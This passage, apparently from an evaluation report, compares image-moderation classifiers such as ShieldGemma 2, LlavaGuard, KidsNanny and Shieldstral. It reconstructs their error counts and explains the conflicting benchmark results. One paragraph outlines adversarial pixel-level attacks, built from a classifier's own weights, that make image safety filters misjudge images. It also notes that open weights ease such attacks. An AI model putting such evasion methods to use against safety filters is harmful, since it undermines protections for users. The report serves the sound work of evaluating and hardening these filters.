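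LlavaGuard's results with its own prompt are especially hard to interpret because that prompt covers nine categories, including weapons and nudity. A picture of a soldier with a rifle might break LlavaGuard's weapons rule without breaking Google's violence policy. If Google counted every "Unsafe" answer as a flag, an answer that was correct under LlavaGuard's prompt would have been scored as an error.

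LlavaGuard did far better on its developers' own test, which used images that people had labelled by LlavaGuard's policy (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024, *LlavaGuard*). The 7B model had a recall of 91% and a precision of 88%. GPT-4o missed 44% of the unsafe images, whereas its smaller relative, GPT-4o mini, missed almost none on Google's benchmark. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and policies differ, but each team found that its own model did best on images labelled by its own rules.

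### What Google did not report

Google published no test of how well ShieldGemma 2 follows policies that developers write themselves. Helff and colleagues tested this for LlavaGuard by declaring a category allowed and checking whether LlavaGuard then passed images it should previously have blocked. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later tested ShieldGemma 2 with changed policies and reported an average F1 of 36.1.

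Google also reports no results by demographic group. It states only that the model "met internal guidelines" after an assessment that included fairness. Developers cannot tell from Google's figures whether the model flags women in swimwear more often than men in swimwear, or street scenes in Lagos more often than street scenes in Oslo. Google's tests also do not cover regional differences in what people consider harmful. *Going PLACES* (2026) found that ShieldGemma 2 did not flag 55.5% of the images that participants in the Global South had marked as harmful, though some were marked for reasons outside the model's policies.

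Google's internal benchmark is entirely synthetic, so the published evidence on real photographs comes from roughly 300 images in UnsafeBench. Google combined the results for those photographs with the results for AI-generated images, though performance can differ between the two. Qu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter had an F1 of 83 on real-world sexual images and 73 on AI-generated ones.

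Google also did not report tests on images altered to evade the filter. Qu and colleagues made such images by changing each pixel very slightly, using the classifier's own parameters to find the most damaging changes. Under one of these attacks, conventional classifiers misjudged almost every image they had previously judged correctly. LLaVA, a vision-language model, still judged 59% to 71% correctly, and a version fine-tuned for image safety judged about 90% correctly. ShieldGemma 2 is also a fine-tuned vision-language model, so it may resist such changes fairly well. But the omission is important because anyone can download ShieldGemma 2's weights and use them to design an attack.

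## Tests published since the release

Other teams' test results for ShieldGemma 2 conflict with Google's and with each other. A company with a rival filter reported that the model flagged most of the acceptable images in a test set about sexual content. Researchers led by Google DeepMind reported that the model did not flag most of the images that people had marked as sexually explicit. Differences in labels explain part of the conflict, and differences in how each team ran the model probably explain much of the rest.

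### KidsNanny's test on sexual images

KidsNanny is a filter for children's services, made by Vartit Technology. It screens each image with a small classifier and an object detector, then sends the names of the detected objects and any text in the image to a language model. In March 2026 its developers compared it with ShieldGemma 2, LlavaGuard and four small classifiers on the 1,054 UnsafeBench images in the sexual category. They kept the original labels, which mark 683 images as unsafe and 371 as safe.

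The developers acknowledge in *KidsNanny* that testing their own product against its rivals is a conflict of interest. They also keep the product's exact components secret, so nobody else can reproduce its results. ShieldGemma 2's results should be easier to reproduce because its weights are open, but the paper gives neither the prompt nor the threshold it used.

ShieldGemma 2 classified 64.80% of the images correctly, with an F1 score of 76.68, and took 1,136 milliseconds per image on one consumer graphics card. LlavaGuard classified 80.36% correctly but took 4,138 milliseconds. KidsNanny classified 81.40% correctly and took 120 milliseconds.

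The paper doesn't report how many images ShieldGemma 2 misclassified, but its percentages imply the counts. An accuracy of 64.80% means 683 correct decisions and 371 wrong ones. F1 is twice the number of violations caught, divided by that doubled number plus all the wrong decisions, so an F1 of 76.68 means the model caught about 610 unsafe images. That leaves 73 unsafe images missed, 298 safe images wrongly flagged and 73 safe images correctly passed.

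These counts don't match the precision of 64.96% and recall of 93.56% that the paper also reports for ShieldGemma 2. Those figures imply about 639 caught, 345 false alarms and an accuracy of only 63.1%.

| Filter | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correctly passed | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2, from accuracy and F1 | 610 | 73 | 298 | 73 | 64.8% | 76.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2, from precision and recall | 639 | 44 | 345 | 26 | 63.1% | 76.7 |
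| LlavaGuard | 567 | 116 | 91 | 280 | 80.4% | 84.6 |
| KidsNanny | 610 | 73 | 123 | 248 | 81.4% | 86.2 |
| Flagging every image | 683 | 0 | 371 | 0 | 64.8% | 78.6 |

The same arithmetic reproduces the published figures for every other system in the comparison, so the mistake seems to affect only ShieldGemma 2. Under either reconstruction, the model wrongly flagged at least 80% of the safe images. Flagging all 1,054 images would have given the same accuracy and a higher F1.

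This poor result still has a higher F1 than the 64.2 Google reported on its relabelled UnsafeBench images, mainly because 65% of the images in this test count as unsafe, which makes a high F1 easy to reach. With the error rates from Google's internal benchmark, ShieldGemma 2 would have scored about 92 here. LlavaGuard's F1 rose much further, from 42.1 on Google's labels to 84.6 on the original ones. Qu and colleagues had already measured an F1 of 84.7 for GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, on this category with the original labels.

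The developers also tested ShieldGemma 2 on images that contain text. In 257 images with both visual content and text, it caught 62 of the 155 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 23 of the 102 safe ones. In another 44 images, where the danger lies mainly in the words, it caught 21 of 25 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 14 of 19 safe ones. The developers took these results to confirm Google's warning about text in images. But 21 of 25 is a fairly high catch rate, and with so few images the true rate could be from about 65% to 94%.

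A more serious problem is that ShieldGemma 2 missed 93 unsafe images among the 257 but at most 73 among all 1,054, which include the 257. That's impossible if both results come from the same run. Either the developers changed the settings between runs or at least one set of figures is wrong, so the test can't show how well the model handles text.

The models did much better when the developers ran them on 11,685 photographs from PASS, a collection that excludes pictures of people. Each model passed about 99% of the photographs. ShieldGemma 2 evidently doesn't flag everything, but a landscape is an easy case for a sexual-content filter, and many real uploads show people.

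### Mistral's comparison on three benchmarks

Mistral tested ShieldGemma 2 against its own classifier, Shieldstral. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 images from VLGuard (a public set of safe and unsafe images), 2,037 from UnsafeBench and 720 from LlavaGuard's test set. The model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, gives these F1 scores; the mean in the last column was calculated for this report.

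| Model | VLGuard | UnsafeBench | LlavaGuard's set | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 97.7 | 81.8 | 72.0 | 83.8 |
| OmniGuard 7B | 88.5 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 77.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety 4B | 84.2 | 67.7 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 69.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 71.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 4B | 61.3 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 59.9 | 30.8 | 21.9 | 37.5 |

Shieldstral is smaller than ShieldGemma 2, so size doesn't explain the gap. Meta's classifier, Llama Guard 4, is three times as large as ShieldGemma 2 and did worse than it on all three test sets. Calvi and colleagues attribute Llama Guard 4's low scores to a design centred on conversations.

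ShieldGemma 2 is at a disadvantage in this comparison because the benchmarks cover more kinds of harm than its three default policies. In UnsafeBench, the sexual category holds 683 of the full dataset's 4,048 unsafe images, and the self-harm category holds 185. Even if all of the roughly 950 images in the violence category were unsafe, these three categories would hold only about 45% of the unsafe images. A filter that flagged all of those images and nothing else would have an F1 of 62.

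This ceiling is approximate because some pictures in other categories, such as gore filed under shocking content, also break Google's policies. Still, it shows that a perfect three-policy filter could fall well short of Shieldstral's 81.8.

The handicap also depends on the prompt. In its model card and the evaluation section of its report, Mistral gives a threshold of 0.5 for ShieldGemma 2 but doesn't give the prompt or explain how it combined several policy scores into one decision. If Mistral used the default policies, it penalised the model for passing images that those policies allow. If it wrote a broader policy to match each benchmark, it was testing the model on something Google had not fine-tuned it to do.

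ShieldGemma 2 might also barely distinguish safe images from unsafe ones, since its scores on two of these sets are close to what a filter would get by flagging every image. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested an older Meta classifier that passed every image, so its accuracy equals the share of safe images, which was 55.8% on VLGuard and 61.9% on UnsafeBench. With those shares, flagging every image would give an F1 score of 61.3 on VLGuard and 55.2 on UnsafeBench. ShieldGemma 2 scored 61.3 and 54.9.

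A careful filter with a narrow policy could get the same numbers. For example, a precision of 90% and a recall of 46.5% also give an F1 of 61.3. Mistral could settle this by publishing precision and recall. About a quarter of the images in Zhu and colleagues' version of LlavaGuard's set were unsafe, so flagging every image would give an F1 of 40. ShieldGemma 2's 56.2 is clearly better, provided that Mistral's copy, which lacked some images, had a similar share of unsafe ones.

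Shieldstral also had an advantage. Calvi and colleagues trained it on public safety datasets and wrote separate instructions for each one to fit its labelling conventions. They kept the test images out of its training, but it may still have learned how these benchmarks label images. LlavaGuard likewise did best on the set that its own developers labelled. ShieldGemma 2 had learned Google's narrower rules, which none of the three sets uses.

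### PLACES and harm as seen in Ghana, Nigeria and India

The PLACES study was designed to collect failures of image generators, and its appendix includes a small test of ShieldGemma 2. The researchers worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states. Students typed prompts, saw up to 12 pictures from a pool of seven image generators, and submitted any they considered harmful, along with the kind of harm. Faculty supervisors checked the submissions. The result was 26,139 pairs of prompts and images.

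Most of the researchers work for Google, so they had no rival product to promote. But they argue that existing safety systems miss harms outside the West, and a high pass rate supports that argument.

*Going PLACES* used ShieldGemma 2 to score every image under the three default policies and counted an image as safe if all three scores were below 0.5. About 14,500 images, or 55.5%, passed. The paper breaks this result down by the kind of harm that the students chose.

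| Harm marked by the student | Passed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or graphic imagery | 48.8% | 51.2% |
| Stereotypes and bias | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Other harm | 51.2% | 48.9% |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 55.9% | 44.1% |
| Sexually explicit imagery | 85.5% | 14.5% |

Many of the passes were correct under Google's default policies. Students objected to images of a child greeting an elder with a handshake instead of touching his feet, a man waving with his left hand, and a goddess holding a guitar instead of her traditional instrument, but the policies don't forbid any of these.

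The results for sexual images are harder to interpret because the students used a broader definition than Google's. At the training workshops, the researchers illustrated sexual content with a suggestive picture of a partly unclothed woman and encouraged students to broaden the definition further. One student cited "sexual intimacy" when flagging a picture of two people sharing an umbrella. Google's policy covers only explicit or graphic sexual acts, so it would allow the umbrella picture and perhaps the workshop example. The generators' safety filters probably also removed some of the most explicit pictures before any student saw them.

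Other submissions look like real violations. The prompt "priest sleeping with a sister" produced a naked priest and nun on a bed, which could well count as erotic nudity. The study doesn't report how many of the sexual images were of this kind, so ShieldGemma 2's recall under its own policy could be good or very bad.

The flags on the other images are just as puzzling. ShieldGemma 2 flagged half of the images marked as stereotypes, for which it has no policy, and almost the same share of those marked as violent. The model doesn't seem to have been responding mainly to violence, because it should then have flagged the violent group far more often. Some stereotyped images do contain violence, though. When a student asked for people in Kashmir throwing objects, the generators added stones and guns. The researchers found little agreement between the students' categories and the model's.

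False alarms could explain this, but the study provides no false positive rate because students submitted only images they considered harmful. Calculating one would require relabeling a sample under Google's written policies, which is feasible because the researchers give access to the images on request.

PLACES offers some evidence for filtering images as well as prompts. The researchers ran the first, text-only ShieldGemma on prompts that mix English with a local language, and it flagged only about 5% of them. Of the prompts it flagged when the foreign words were translated into English, 39% passed in their mixed form. An image filter doesn't receive the prompt, so mixing languages can't directly affect its score.

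### Why one test finds too many flags and another too few

Labels can explain much of the PLACES result, but they make KidsNanny's result harder to explain. UnsafeBench's original labels count suggestive pictures as sexual, so the images it labels safe should be fairly tame. A model that followed Google's narrower policy would therefore miss many of the unsafe images and raise few false alarms. KidsNanny's developers found instead that ShieldGemma 2 missed few unsafe images and raised many false alarms.

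Labels also don't affect how many images a model flags. ShieldGemma 2 flagged between 86% and 93% of the images in KidsNanny's test, but Google's results on the same category imply a much lower share. With Google's prompt, LlavaGuard caught nearly every violation on the internal sexual benchmark. If it did so on UnsafeBench too, its F1 of 42.1 there means that about 27% of its flags were right. Assuming it did at least as well as chance, no more than about 27% of the images were violations. ShieldGemma 2's F1 of 64.2 requires at least 47% of its flags to be right, so under the same assumptions it flagged at most about 56% of the images.

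Google used only the test portion of the category, about a fifth of the images, but chance differences between the samples are unlikely to produce such a gap. The two teams must have run the model differently, or one of them made a mistake.

A low threshold is one possible cause. KidsNanny's developers say they applied a consistent threshold to all models but don't give its value. A threshold far below 0.5 would flag more borderline pictures and still let landscapes through, which fits the PASS result. PLACES used a threshold of 0.5, close to the best setting on Google's internal benchmark, so an unusual threshold probably doesn't explain the sexual images that ShieldGemma 2 passed there.

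Test results also depend on how a team combines the three scores. Flagging an image when any score exceeds 0.5 catches at least as many images as using one policy alone. PLACES used this rule, and ShieldGemma 2 still passed 85.5% of the images marked as sexual, so the sexual policy alone can't have flagged more than 14.5%. The same rule flagged about half of the stereotype images. If KidsNanny's developers also combined the scores, some of the false alarms they reported may have come from the violence or dangerous-content policy.

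A different prompt could have a similar effect, and one written for a children's service would probably make the classifier flag more images. *Going PLACES* states that its researchers used the default categories, and KidsNanny's developers mention only default configurations.

The results in KidsNanny and PLACES don't fit a filter with reversed decisions. A tester could have made that mistake by following a comment in Hugging Face's code that confuses the scores for Yes and No. But a reversed filter would have flagged nearly all of KidsNanny's PASS photographs. In PLACES, it would have passed an image only if the model scored it as violating all three policies, and it's hard to believe that this was true of more than half of the images.

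The PLACES results probably reflect a difference between what students and Google meant by sexual content. In KidsNanny, the threshold, the prompt or the way the scores were combined probably made the model far too strict, but the figures are inconsistent, so a simple error is also possible. Anyone could check the KidsNanny explanation by running the sexual policy alone over the same 1,054 images and publishing the scores.

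### Newer classifiers and general models

Three other recent comparisons of safety classifiers don't include ShieldGemma 2 but give a rough idea of the alternatives. Zhu and colleagues tested general vision-language models on the same three benchmarks that Mistral used. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from Alibaba, averaged an F1 of 75.2 without special training for moderation, and GPT-4o averaged 66.3. Their own classifier, OmniGuard, averaged about 75 with only 3 or 7 billion parameters. ShieldGemma 2 averaged 57.5 in Mistral's test.

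The two tables aren't fully comparable. LlavaGuard's scores differ by less than two points between them, but OmniGuard 7B scored 79.1 on VLGuard in its developers' test and 88.5 in Mistral's.

Other results vary even more with the set-up. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 43.0 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 on LlavaGuard's test set, where Mistral had measured 70.0. Like Mistral, Wang and Zhu's team also tested a model they had built, an 8-billion-parameter classifier. It scored 94.1 on VLGuard and 71.7 on LlavaGuard's set, similar to Shieldstral's results.

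Large general models may now make a separate image classifier unnecessary for some services. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on text, images, audio and video and concluded that general models moderate content well without special training if they are large enough. Dedicated classifiers often flagged harmless requests that resembled attacks, and some flagged blank images or silence that the researchers had substituted for the original inputs.

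Qwen3-VL-235B has nearly 60 times as many parameters as ShieldGemma 2 and is much more expensive to run, which matters to a service that must check every picture. Shieldstral, another small open classifier, has stronger published results than ShieldGemma 2. A developer choosing between the two would still need to test both with the service's own images and rules.
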